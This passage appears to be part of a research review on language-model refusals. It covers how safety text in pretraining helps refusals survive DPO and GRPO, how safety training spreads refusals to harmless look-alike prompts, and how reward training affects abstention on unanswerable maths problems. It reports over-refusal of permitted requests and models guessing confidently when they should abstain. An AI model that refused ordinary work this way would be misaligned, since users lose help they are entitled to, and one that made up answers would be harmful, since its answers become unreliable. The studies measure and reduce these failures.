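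The best evidence on chatbot text comes from Olmo 3, a model family with published training data. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each XSTest prompt from the 7-billion-parameter base model. The model refused 56.3% of the time on unsafe prompts and 5.5% on safe ones, and it never refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Its training data includes documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some come from general pretraining and some from midtraining, a later stage of training on selected text that comes before fine-tuning. Measuring how much these chatbot-style refusals contributed to the 56.3% would require retraining the model without them.

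An older and smaller model from the same family behaved differently. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the published checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-1B on 60 AdvBench prompts. The base model refused few of the prompts, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage after the first, but it shows that almost all of the refusal that preference tuning inherits in this model first appears in the SFT checkpoint.

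### Six branches of one model

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Cen Lu, Yung-Chen Tang and Andrea Cavallaro used OLMo-2-1B to test whether pretraining still matters once SFT has taught the model to refuse. They started from a checkpoint early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, which they call branches, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source.

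Two branches used general web text, filtered in different ways. A third used web pages about mathematics, and a fourth used synthetic educational text. The "normative" branch used writing about how AI models ought to behave, including OpenAI's published specification for its models, discussions of alignment and surveys of people's values. The safety branch used harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers to them, and critiques or revisions of those drafts, much like the critiques and revisions that Anthropic's model wrote for Constitutional AI.

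All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 instruction-answer examples, including some refusals. Lu and colleagues measured refusal by averaging the rates on AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe half of XSTest. After SFT, the baseline web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. The two also differed by only about a point in general capability and in instruction following.

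Next came DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1 and each branch's own SFT checkpoint as its reference model. These pairs reward helpful answers, and nothing in the training was meant to change refusals. The researchers defined refusal erosion, E, as the refusal rate before this stage minus the rate after it:

E = R(after SFT) − R(after preference tuning)

A branch's protection, P, is the amount by which its erosion falls short of the web branch's:

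P = E(web) − E(branch)

The web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0, a difference of 8.2 points. The web branch started slightly higher but ended at about 57%, compared with about 64% for the safety branch. The safety branch's drop was smaller by 3.3 points on AdvBench, 5.2 on BeaverTails and 16.2 on XSTest. About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appeared in the sources of the safety text, so the researchers excluded every overlapping prompt before calculating these figures.

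The web branch also lost more refusals than the safety branch when the change is measured in odds instead of percentage points. On average, DPO multiplied the web branch's odds of not refusing by about 6.4 and the safety branch's by about 4.2. If the safety branch's odds had changed by the same factor as the web branch's, that branch would have ended at 54% refusal instead of 64%.

### Other data, another algorithm and another model

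Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the web and safety branches with different preference data, with GRPO in place of DPO, and with a different model. Each result in the table is an average over three training runs.

| Training after SFT | Refusal lost by the web branch (points) | Refusal lost by the safety branch (points) | Protection (points) | Share of the web branch's loss avoided |
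|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 25% |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 64% |
| GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 42% |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, with Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 58% |

Chatbot Arena's preferences come from people voting on pairs of answers on a website, while UltraFeedback's come from an AI judge. With Chatbot Arena, the safety branch's refusal rate fell only 2.3 points less than the web branch's, but this dataset was smaller and training on it took about a third as many steps. With both datasets, the safety branch's drop was a quarter smaller than the web branch's. At a lower learning rate on UltraFeedback, both branches' refusal rates fell less and ended up similar, although the safety branch's drop was still the smaller one.

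The GRPO runs are the clearest case of refusals declining as a side effect of training. In one, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to 1,000. In the other, called Countdown, it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Both tasks rewarded correct answers, and no prompt invited a refusal. Both branches improved from near zero to about 59% on the first task and reached about 40% on the second, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 17 to 18 points.

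GRPO's KL penalty could do little to prevent the loss of refusals in either branch. It applies to departures from the reference model only in sampled answers, which here were all answers to arithmetic problems, so it did not directly penalize changes in how the model answered harmful requests. Those changes must have spread through weights that both kinds of prompt share.

Arithmetic training does not have to reduce refusals this much. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents reinforcement learning with program-checked answers as a way to improve reasoning without degrading safety. Lu and colleagues' models were small and early in pretraining, and their refusals may have been unusually easy to train away.

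The Pythia run used a 1-billion-parameter model at a similar point in its pretraining. Its two branches were less well matched. After SFT, the safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web branch 84.3%. After DPO, the safety branch refused 69.1% and the web branch 59.0%. Lu and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because of the unequal start. But the safety branch started with the lower refusal rate, so the unequal start can't explain why it finished ahead.

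### Which text protected refusals, and when

Most of the other sources did not protect refusals. The second kind of web text and the mathematical text gave no benefit. The normative text helped slightly on AdvBench and XSTest but made erosion worse on BeaverTails.

The normative branch matters for the dispute about base models. Lu and colleagues searched a sample of 4,000 documents from each source and found more explicit refusal phrases in the normative text than in the safety text. If copying such phrases had made refusals durable, the normative branch should have kept its refusals best. Stock refusals in pretraining data may well teach a base model to refuse, but here having more of them didn't make the refusals from SFT last longer.

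Lu and colleagues suspect that refusals are harder to erode when the model has learned them together with reasons why a request is harmful. The synthetic educational text fits this idea badly because it wasn't about safety, yet it gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and a little on AdvBench. After DPO, that branch's overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's (p = 0.59), while every other branch's was significantly lower. With three runs per branch, this test could easily miss a real difference. Still, the synthetic branch makes it hard to say that only safety content mattered.

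Extra pretraining of any kind may also have helped a little. A seventh model went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT and DPO, without the extra 500 million tokens. It started at 87.6% refusal and lost 37.8 points, 5.6 more than the web branch.

The safety text contained only 219 million distinct tokens, so the model had gone through it 2.3 times. The repetition made little difference on XSTest, where the loss was 35.3 points after a single pass, compared with 35.7 for the full window and 51.2 for web text in the same set of runs.

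To test whether the safety text had to come last, the researchers trained two more branches on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how much refusal each lost under DPO.

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 points | 12.7 points |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 points | 44.2 points |
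| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 34.8 points | 50.7 points |

Across the three sets, the average loss was 20.9 points for the branch that trained on safety text last and 35.9 points for the branch that trained on it first. Both branches had trained on the same material, so exposure alone didn't protect refusals. Another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text were enough to remove the benefit.

In a larger study of timing, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added conversations in which an assistant refused and versions of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, starting at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. In another run they used only safe text throughout. All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included safety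 data, followed by fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. After this fine-tuning, the model that had started the safety material after 20% of the tokens was the hardest to get harmful answers from with ordinary sampling.

Starting at 60% did not work as well as starting at 20%, even though both schedules ended with the same kind of material, so the most recent text is not all that matters. The two studies are compatible because the benefit in the order test disappeared when the safety material was removed before fine-tuning, and neither of these schedules removed it. Sam and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded after supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much refusal a model loses to DPO or GRPO. Together the studies suggest that safety text should continue to the end of pretraining, and that its earlier use may matter too.

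### What a matched refusal rate leaves out

The web branch's refusal rate started 1.3 points higher than the other branch's and finished about 7 points lower, although both went through identical training that did not target refusal. This contradicts a simple form of the thesis about starting policies, that a model which refuses more before preference tuning will refuse more after it. A developer who used the refusal rates of the two SFT checkpoints to predict which would refuse more after tuning would have picked the wrong one.

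The measured refusal rate only approximates the refusal prior, however. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. Each prompt therefore produced one answer, and the rate is the share of those answers that were refusals. A prompt the model would refuse 60% of the time in ordinary sampling will usually count the same as one it would refuse 95% of the time.

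Suppose two models each refuse nine out of ten harmful prompts under greedy decoding. On those nine prompts, the first model's probability of refusing is 60% and the second's is 95%. Preference tuning then multiplies the odds of compliance by 6 in both. The first model's probability of refusing falls to 20%, so its greedy answers switch to compliance and its measured refusal rate drops from 90% to zero. The second model's probability falls only to 76%, so its measured rate stays at 90%. Measuring greedy refusals before tuning would not have revealed the large difference in their initial probabilities of refusing.

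In the experiment, the safety text may similarly have made the same refusals more probable without adding new ones. The branches would then have had different priors after SFT, and the safety branch would have kept more refusals because it started DPO more likely to refuse each prompt. In that case, the starting policy did predict the outcome, but the usual way of measuring it missed the difference. Sampling each prompt many times before DPO, or comparing the probabilities of refusing and complying, would show whether this happened.

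Lu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that pretraining leaves an imprint which affects how a model responds to further training but doesn't show in its behaviour after SFT. Two models could give identical probabilities to every answer and still change differently, because an update to weights shared across prompts depends on how each network represents those prompts. If so, even a perfect measurement of the refusal prior would not be enough to predict how a model will change.

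The checks on the mechanism don't show which of the two readings is right. In a single pair of runs, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer. This rules out the explanation that the safety branch kept its refusals because DPO hardly changed it. The internal representations of harmful prompts also shifted by similar amounts, and a test based on the refusal direction did not cleanly separate the branches. DPO removed about a third of the web branch's refusals but taught neither branch much that carried over to new preference pairs. Afterwards, accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was 49.3% for the web branch and 50.0% for the safety branch, about what guessing would give.

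The branches' refusal rates were probably not quite matched at the start. A test of whether all six branches had the same average refusal rate after SFT gave F = 3.3, which for six branches with three runs each corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. After DPO the same test gave F = 16.4 and a p-value of 0.00005, so the differences had become much clearer. The similar MMLU scores are weak evidence that capability was matched, because both branches scored about 25%, which is chance level on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

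None of this tests what happens when the reward targets refusals. In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, the reward largely determined the refusal style, whatever the model had done before. Lu and colleagues studied a behaviour that the training signal did not target, where the model's history can have more influence.

### How much text the effect requires

When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later checkpoints of the same model, protection shrank quickly as the last 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. These figures cover all the test prompts, including the overlapping ones, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points given earlier.

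| Tokens before the final window | Window's share of those tokens | Protection under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across runs, so it could easily be zero. At 4 trillion tokens the advantage had disappeared. After DPO, the safety branch refused 80.7% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and the web branch refused 84.7%. The two branches were within a point of each other on the other two sets.

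The later checkpoints differ from the first in other ways besides the window's share. The web branch that started from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with 57% for the one that started at 49 billion tokens, so safety text had fewer lost refusals to prevent. On AdvBench, both branches refused more than 99% of prompts, so the benchmark could show almost no difference between them.

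A second check supports the explanation that the effect depends on the safety text's share of earlier training. This time, the researchers shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. Fifty million tokens of safety text, about 0.1% of the earlier training, still had a clear effect, but 5 million, about 0.01%, had almost none. The amount of safety text therefore matters even at the same checkpoint, although the effect at 0.1% was clearer here than at the 504-billion-token checkpoint.

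If the share of training tokens is what counts, a developer with a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 4 billion tokens of safety text to reach 0.1% and 40 billion to reach 1%. The text that Lu and colleagues collected would have to be repeated about 18 times to reach the smaller total and more than 180 times to reach the larger. Some final training stages are long enough, such as Olmo 3's midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens, but those tokens came from sources such as mathematics, code, web pages and scientific papers. Nobody has shown that the share needed stays constant as models grow, and all the branches in this experiment had only about 1 billion parameters. Midtraining on documents about how an AI model should behave is a related approach with separate evidence.

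### The safety branch also kept its mistaken refusals

Lu and colleagues identified refusals by looking for any of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", in the first 300 characters of an answer. Because such phrases are an unreliable sign of refusal, they checked the method against WildGuard, a classifier that judges the whole answer. The two agreed on 97–99% of answers. For this check they generated longer answers and added OR-Bench's toxic prompts and its hard subset of harmless prompts. The table shows how many fewer points of refusal the safety branch lost than the web branch.

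| Prompts | Protection by stock phrases | Protection by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| BeaverTails, without overlapping prompts | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| OR-Bench, hard but harmless prompts | 13.5 | 12.8 |

By either method, the protection was largest on the harmless prompts. DPO removed both over-refusals and useful refusals from the web branch, and the safety branch resisted both changes. Lu and colleagues interpret this as the safety branch retaining a broad tendency to refuse, not a better ability to recognise harm. This is consistent with the correlation across finished models, where those that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more safe ones.

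A model that refuses more harmful requests does not always refuse more harmless ones. In the Pythia run, the safety branch refused about 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the web branch after DPO, but the two branches refused almost the same share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts (37.7% for the safety branch and 37.8% for the web branch). Whatever kept over-refusals in place in OLMo either had no effect on them in Pythia or was counteracted there.

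The extra refusals in OLMo also did little to reduce harmful output. WildGuard's harm ratings differed at most weakly between the branches. A 1-billion-parameter model may fail to give useful instructions for a crime even when it doesn't refuse. Even for the much larger Olmo 3 base model, Wang and colleagues found that only 62% of non-refusals to XSTest's unsafe prompts were harmful.

The safety branch scored slightly lower on capability, averaging 40.2% on four general tests after DPO against 41.1% for the web branch. That gap was already there after SFT. A developer using DPO to reduce over-refusal would have found the safety branch harder to correct, and could not have predicted this from the refusal rate on harmful prompts before training.

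## Refusal of harmless requests before and after reinforcement learning

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless prompts even when the training data only shows refusals of harmful ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-8B learned to refuse harmful political requests. Its refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on such requests, and from 2% to 74% on XSTest's safe prompts. The model's low initial rate of over-refusal did not predict this increase.

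Most research on why refusals spread like this concerns supervised fine-tuning, which usually produces the starting policy for reinforcement learning. Two experiments, one with PPO and one with GRPO, show how reinforcement learning then affects refusals of harmless prompts.

### How training on one prompt changes another

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its answers to others. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect on the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

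Let z(x) be the model's scores for all possible first tokens, ∇z(x) the matrix of their gradients with respect to the weights, and G the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. A training step of size η on x changes the weights by −η∇z(x)ᵀG. The scores on x′ therefore change by about

Δz(x′) = −η · K(x′,x) · G, where K(x′,x) = ∇z(x′)∇z(x)ᵀ

K is called the kernel. If it is close to zero, a refusal learned on x has almost no effect on the model's response to x′. If it is large, training on x changes the response to x′ almost as much as the response to x.

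Suppose 60% of any change in the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt carries over to a look-alike, a harmless prompt that resembles it. Training raises the refusal rate on the harmful prompt from 1% to 99%, which adds 9.2 to its log-odds and 5.5 to the look-alike's. If the model refused the look-alike 1% of the time before training, it now refuses 71% of the time. A look-alike that started at 0.1% ends at 20%, and one that started at 10% ends at 97%. In this example, the final refusal rate depends heavily on both the initial rate and the similarity between the prompts. If the prompts were less similar and only 20% of the change carried over, the look-alike that started at 1% would end at 6%.

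Lu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. During training, they estimated the kernel for small sets of harmful, look-alike and ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful and look-alike prompts started high and stayed about the same. The models learned to refuse, but they did not learn to treat the two kinds of prompt more differently.

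Refusals also became more likely on ordinary prompts, such as one asking how a hurricane forms. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave stock refusal phrases a total probability of about 10% on such prompts. Greedy decoding would rarely produce these refusals, but PPO or GRPO starting from that checkpoint would sample a refusal about once in ten answers.

Lu, Xu and colleagues report only the overall size of their kernel estimates, which measures how much training on one prompt moves the scores on another but not whether it moves them towards refusal.

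### Contrastive refinement

The proposed remedy, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), is a short extra stage before safety training. It uses 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts, to train the model's activations at a middle layer. Training moves activations for prompts of the same kind closer together and those for different kinds further apart. It pushes hardest on the pairs that the model separates worst. The later layers stay frozen. The stage took less than a minute, and the model then went through the same safety training as before.

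The table compares this method with standard safety training and with a version that added the XSTest look-alikes to the fine-tuning data. None of the OR-Bench prompts were in the training data.

| Model | OR-Bench refusals, standard training | With look-alikes added to the data | With DCR first | Safe answers to harmful prompts, standard → DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% | 72% → 81% |
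| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% | 93% → 91% |

For the smallest model, two of the paper's supplementary tables imply 7% refusals instead of 17%, but either figure is an improvement. The gains came with a tradeoff in the two larger models, as a judge model preferred their answers to those of the standard version only about 46% of the time.

Lu, Xu and colleagues also try to prove that separating the activations limits the kernel, but the proof doesn't work as written. One step assumes that the product of two gradients' sizes is no larger than their inner product, when in general it is at least as large. Their measurements are better evidence, since the estimated similarity between harmful and look-alike prompts was much lower after the contrastive stage.

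### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually contains harmless text. If someone asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, the mentions of a filing cabinet, documents and an office are harmless. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these cues refusal triggers, which can be as general as "Can you help me".

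To isolate the triggers, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. The filing cabinet prompt became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of each harmless prompt, each less similar to the original than the one before. The last version of the filing cabinet prompt was a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

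Before safety training, an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, whose refusals had mostly been trained away, refused 4% of the harmless prompts closest to the safety training data. After supervised training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of these prompts and 96% of the most distant versions. When helpful answers to harmless prompts made up 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71% of the closest prompts and 45% of the most distant. Refusals became rarer as prompts became less similar to the training data, as the kernel account predicts.

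Llama 2's chat model already showed part of this pattern before this safety training, refusing 22% of the harmless prompts most similar to harmful ones and 3% of the least similar. Training with the same weighting, using a variant of SFT, raised refusals at every level of similarity, to 67% for the most similar prompts and 32% for the least similar.

The proposed fix is to include the harmless rewrites in the training data, with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 on each set, once by SFT and once by PPO. PPO used a rule-based reward that checked answers for harm, plus a KL penalty. They identified refusals by stock phrases.

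| Test | Before training | SFT, general prompts | SFT, matched prompts | PPO, general prompts | PPO, matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Refusals on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Refusals on Koala's everyday prompts | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Refusals on GSM8K | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
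| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The model rarely refused the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set at first, but it refused almost all of them after PPO with general instructions. This is strong evidence against the idea that a low initial refusal rate simply persists through tuning. PPO did have some refusals to reinforce, because the model already refused about one in seven harmful requests on SORRY-Bench.

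Neither the reward nor the KL penalty did much to keep the model answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General instructions seldom resemble harmful requests, so a model that refuses anything suspicious loses little reward on them and incurs little extra penalty. When training from the same starting policy included matched prompts, the refusal rate on the hard subset was 41 percentage points lower, but the model also complied with more harmful requests.

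Refusals spread to fewer harmless requests with PPO than with SFT. When the harmless data consisted of general instructions, the SFT model refused nearly every GSM8K problem and the PPO model refused none. The two methods differ in several ways, including PPO's KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused this.

The uncensored model's low refusal rate may also have been misleading. Llama 3 had learned to refuse before someone trained the refusals away, and it may have relearned them more readily than a model that had never refused. Repeating the PPO runs from a base model with a similar refusal rate would help test this.

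The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both together. Training on explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals with safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

### Gradients that favour refusing

Xue and colleagues' models refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts, even with matched harmless prompts in their training data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* why over-refusal persists when the training data includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with the correct, helpful answers.

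They track how strongly a model prefers a refusal to a helpful answer on a look-alike x:

m(x) = log π(refusal|x) − log π(helpful answer|x)

Let g_R and g_H be the gradients of the training loss for the refusal and the helpful answer, and let ḡ be the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. One small step of size η along the harmful prompts' gradient changes the preference by approximately

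Δm = η · ⟨g_R − g_H, ḡ⟩

The model therefore becomes more likely to refuse the harmless look-alike whenever the harmful prompts' gradient aligns more closely with refusing than with helping. The size of the kernel alone does not show whether the shift is towards refusing or helping.

Chen and colleagues measured these gradients in Google's Gemma 7B and in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. At checkpoints throughout training, 70% to 84% of look-alikes met a condition guaranteeing that a small enough training step would push the model towards refusing them. The predicted pushes were only a rough guide to the actual changes, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37.

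The harmful prompts' gradients also pointed in similar directions. In the smaller Llama 2 model, ten directions accounted for 78% of the gradients' total squared length, compared with 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. When the researchers attached the same refusals to harmless prompts, the figure was 57%. This suggests that repetitive refusals explain part of the concentration and that the harmful prompts add to it.

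When the model trains on a look-alike with a helpful answer, their method, GOAL, removes the part of the update that lies along these ten directions. For most look-alikes, this part raised the probability of the helpful answer, but it raised the probability of a refusal more. GOAL leaves the updates from harmful prompts unchanged. It also adds a contrastive loss, similar to the one in DCR, to separate the model's representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes.

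The training set had only 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 look-alikes. In the smaller Llama 2 model, plain SFT on this set reduced refusals on held-out OR-Bench hard prompts from 74% to 34%, and GOAL reduced them to 23%. The refusal rate was 28% after removing the ten directions without the contrastive loss, and 31% with the contrastive loss alone. Removing random directions instead gave 40%, worse than plain SFT, so the choice of directions mattered. The share of safe answers to JailbreakBench's harmful prompts stayed at 96% with GOAL.

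In one control run, halving the weight of harmful prompts lowered refusals only from 34% to 31%, while safe answers on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. The theory that these prompts' gradients caused most of the remaining over-refusal predicts a much larger drop in refusals. Chen and colleagues accept that the gradients may not be the only cause.

They also provide an independent test of DCR on models that had already learned to refuse. DCR reduced refusals on the hard prompts by 3 to 7 percentage points more than plain SFT in the Gemma and Llama 2 models, but did about one point worse in Qwen3-8B. These gains are much smaller than those Lu, Xu and colleagues found in base models. One reason may be that the chat models had linked look-alikes to refusal before the contrastive stage began.

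### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can consider more than one interpretation of an ambiguous prompt. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that current models rarely do so and that their reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer the model has already settled on. If so, the tendency to refuse takes effect before the reasoning begins, and more reasoning would do little to reduce over-refusal.

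Researchers gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, and used an automated moderation tool to score the reasoning and the answer separately. The reasoning usually stayed harmless. When it became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too.

These results show that the models seldom explored a harmful interpretation and then returned to a safe answer. They don't show that the models chose their answers before reasoning, because harmful reasoning would accompany harmful answers even if the reasoning determined the answers. The prompts were harmful rather than ambiguous, so the test provides little evidence about how the models reason about harmless requests that look harmful.

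On harmful prompts, Kim and Kumar's method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning for exploring the harmful interpretation, up to a cap, but rewards the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, it rewards the model for being helpful and not refusing. The idea is that considering what a harmful request would involve helps the model recognise when a prompt is harmless.

They used GRPO to train TARS-SFT-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from an earlier project, with groups of eight rollouts and a KL penalty weight of only 0.001. They chose this model because its reasoning was already exploratory. The choice reflects a belief that the starting policy affects exploration, but they did not try another one. Half of the prompts were harmful. The rest were mostly ordinary instructions, with about a tenth from OR-Bench.

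The first version added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. Answers soon became about as safe as the reward could make them, while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The change in reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful.

The second version skipped rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, although the reward favoured more harmful reasoning. Kim and Kumar attribute this to a link between safe reasoning and safe answers in the starting model, which meant that training for safer answers also made the reasoning safer. This result is their clearest sign that the starting policy shaped training, although they did not vary that policy.

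The final version computes separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer in each response. GRPO compares each rollout's reasoning with the other reasoning in its group, and each answer with the other answers. Training can then reinforce exploratory reasoning without also rewarding an unsafe answer. An entropy bonus encourages further variety by rewarding less predictable text. The method still skips rollouts with an answer advantage of zero, so a group of eight equally safe refusals contributes nothing to training.

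The table compares three reward designs that used the same starting policy and training data. The combined score covers how often the model resisted automated attacks that used harmful prompts and how often it answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from XSTest and two other test sets. For the last two columns, another model wrote the first few sentences of reasoning to steer it towards harm, and the moderation tool scored the answer's safety.

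| Reward | Combined score | Safety after harmful reasoning, ClearHarm | Safety after harmful reasoning, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both rewards, applied to the whole response | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR also had a higher combined score than TARS-7B (0.909), a model more than four times its size. Kim and Kumar conclude that SEAR over-refuses less than earlier models.

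The combined score is a poor measure of over-refusal by itself because it also depends on how well the model resists attacks. It is the square root of the average of two squared rates, the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. A score of 0.930 could mean that the model refused 7% of harmless prompts and 7% of attacks succeeded, or that it refused 15% of harmless prompts and no attacks succeeded. Each row describes a single model made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so the scores don't show how much separate runs would differ.

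### How much depends on the starting policy

The PPO and GRPO experiments each used a single starting policy, so the large gap between Xue and colleagues' two PPO runs comes from the harmless training prompts, and the smaller differences between Kim and Kumar's models come from the reward design. Neither experiment can show how much the result would change with a different starting policy.

DCR comes closest to varying the starting model while keeping later training fixed, although it also introduces extra prompts and the later training is supervised. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with most prompts, harmful or not, so its low refusal rate did not predict how far refusals would spread. DCR changed how similarly the model treated harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. This fits the idea from the matched-checkpoint experiment that models can behave alike and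 still respond differently to the same training.

Chen and colleagues gave the same 500 examples to four models with very different refusal rates, which allows a rougher comparison. The table shows the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Before training | After plain SFT | After GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B | 38% | 42% | 30% |
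| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 34% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 41% | 27% |

The highest and lowest refusal rates were 64 percentage points apart before training, 28 points apart after plain SFT and 16 points apart after GOAL. Gemma went from the second-lowest rate to the highest. The models also differed in architecture and earlier training. Gemma's learning rate was one-seventh of the Llama models', so its smaller change may be due more to the training settings than to its starting policy.

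The better comparisons for refusals under reinforcement learning are still OpenAI's PPO runs from two supervised models and the GRPO runs from branches with different pretraining text. Neither tested whether teaching the model to separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes before reinforcement learning would limit the spread of refusals. Running Xue and colleagues' PPO training with and without a DCR stage first would test this. If the model still refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts after DCR, the reward and the choice of training prompts would be the more likely causes. A much lower rate would mean that the starting policy's representations affect over-refusal even when its initial refusal rate does not.

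## Reinforcement learning on unanswerable questions

For some questions, declining is the correct response. If a maths problem leaves out a number needed to solve it, a model that gives a result has made something up. Unlike with over-refusal, developers here want to strengthen a response that the starting policy may rarely give. The experiments use mathematics, factual questions and supplied documents, and none involves harmful requests.

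### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were instruction-tuned. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0.

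All four models abstained less after this training. On word problems with no solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three ended at 1% or below. Abstention fell because it earned no more reward than a wrong answer, while a guess was occasionally right. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to preserve the models' initial tendency to abstain.

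The researchers then replaced part of the training set with unanswerable problems, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by editing the original problems. One example in its instructions changes "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20 white pebbles", which makes the total impossible to calculate. A manual check found that about 87% of the edited problems were unanswerable, so roughly one in eight rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" when the problem had a solution.

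The table compares abstention rates on unanswerable test questions after training with no unanswerable problems and after training with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
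| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Accuracy on solvable math problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less, so the models had learned to tell many solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The evidence is weaker for factual questions, because the test included no answerable ones. A model that replied "I don't know" to all of them would have scored 100%.

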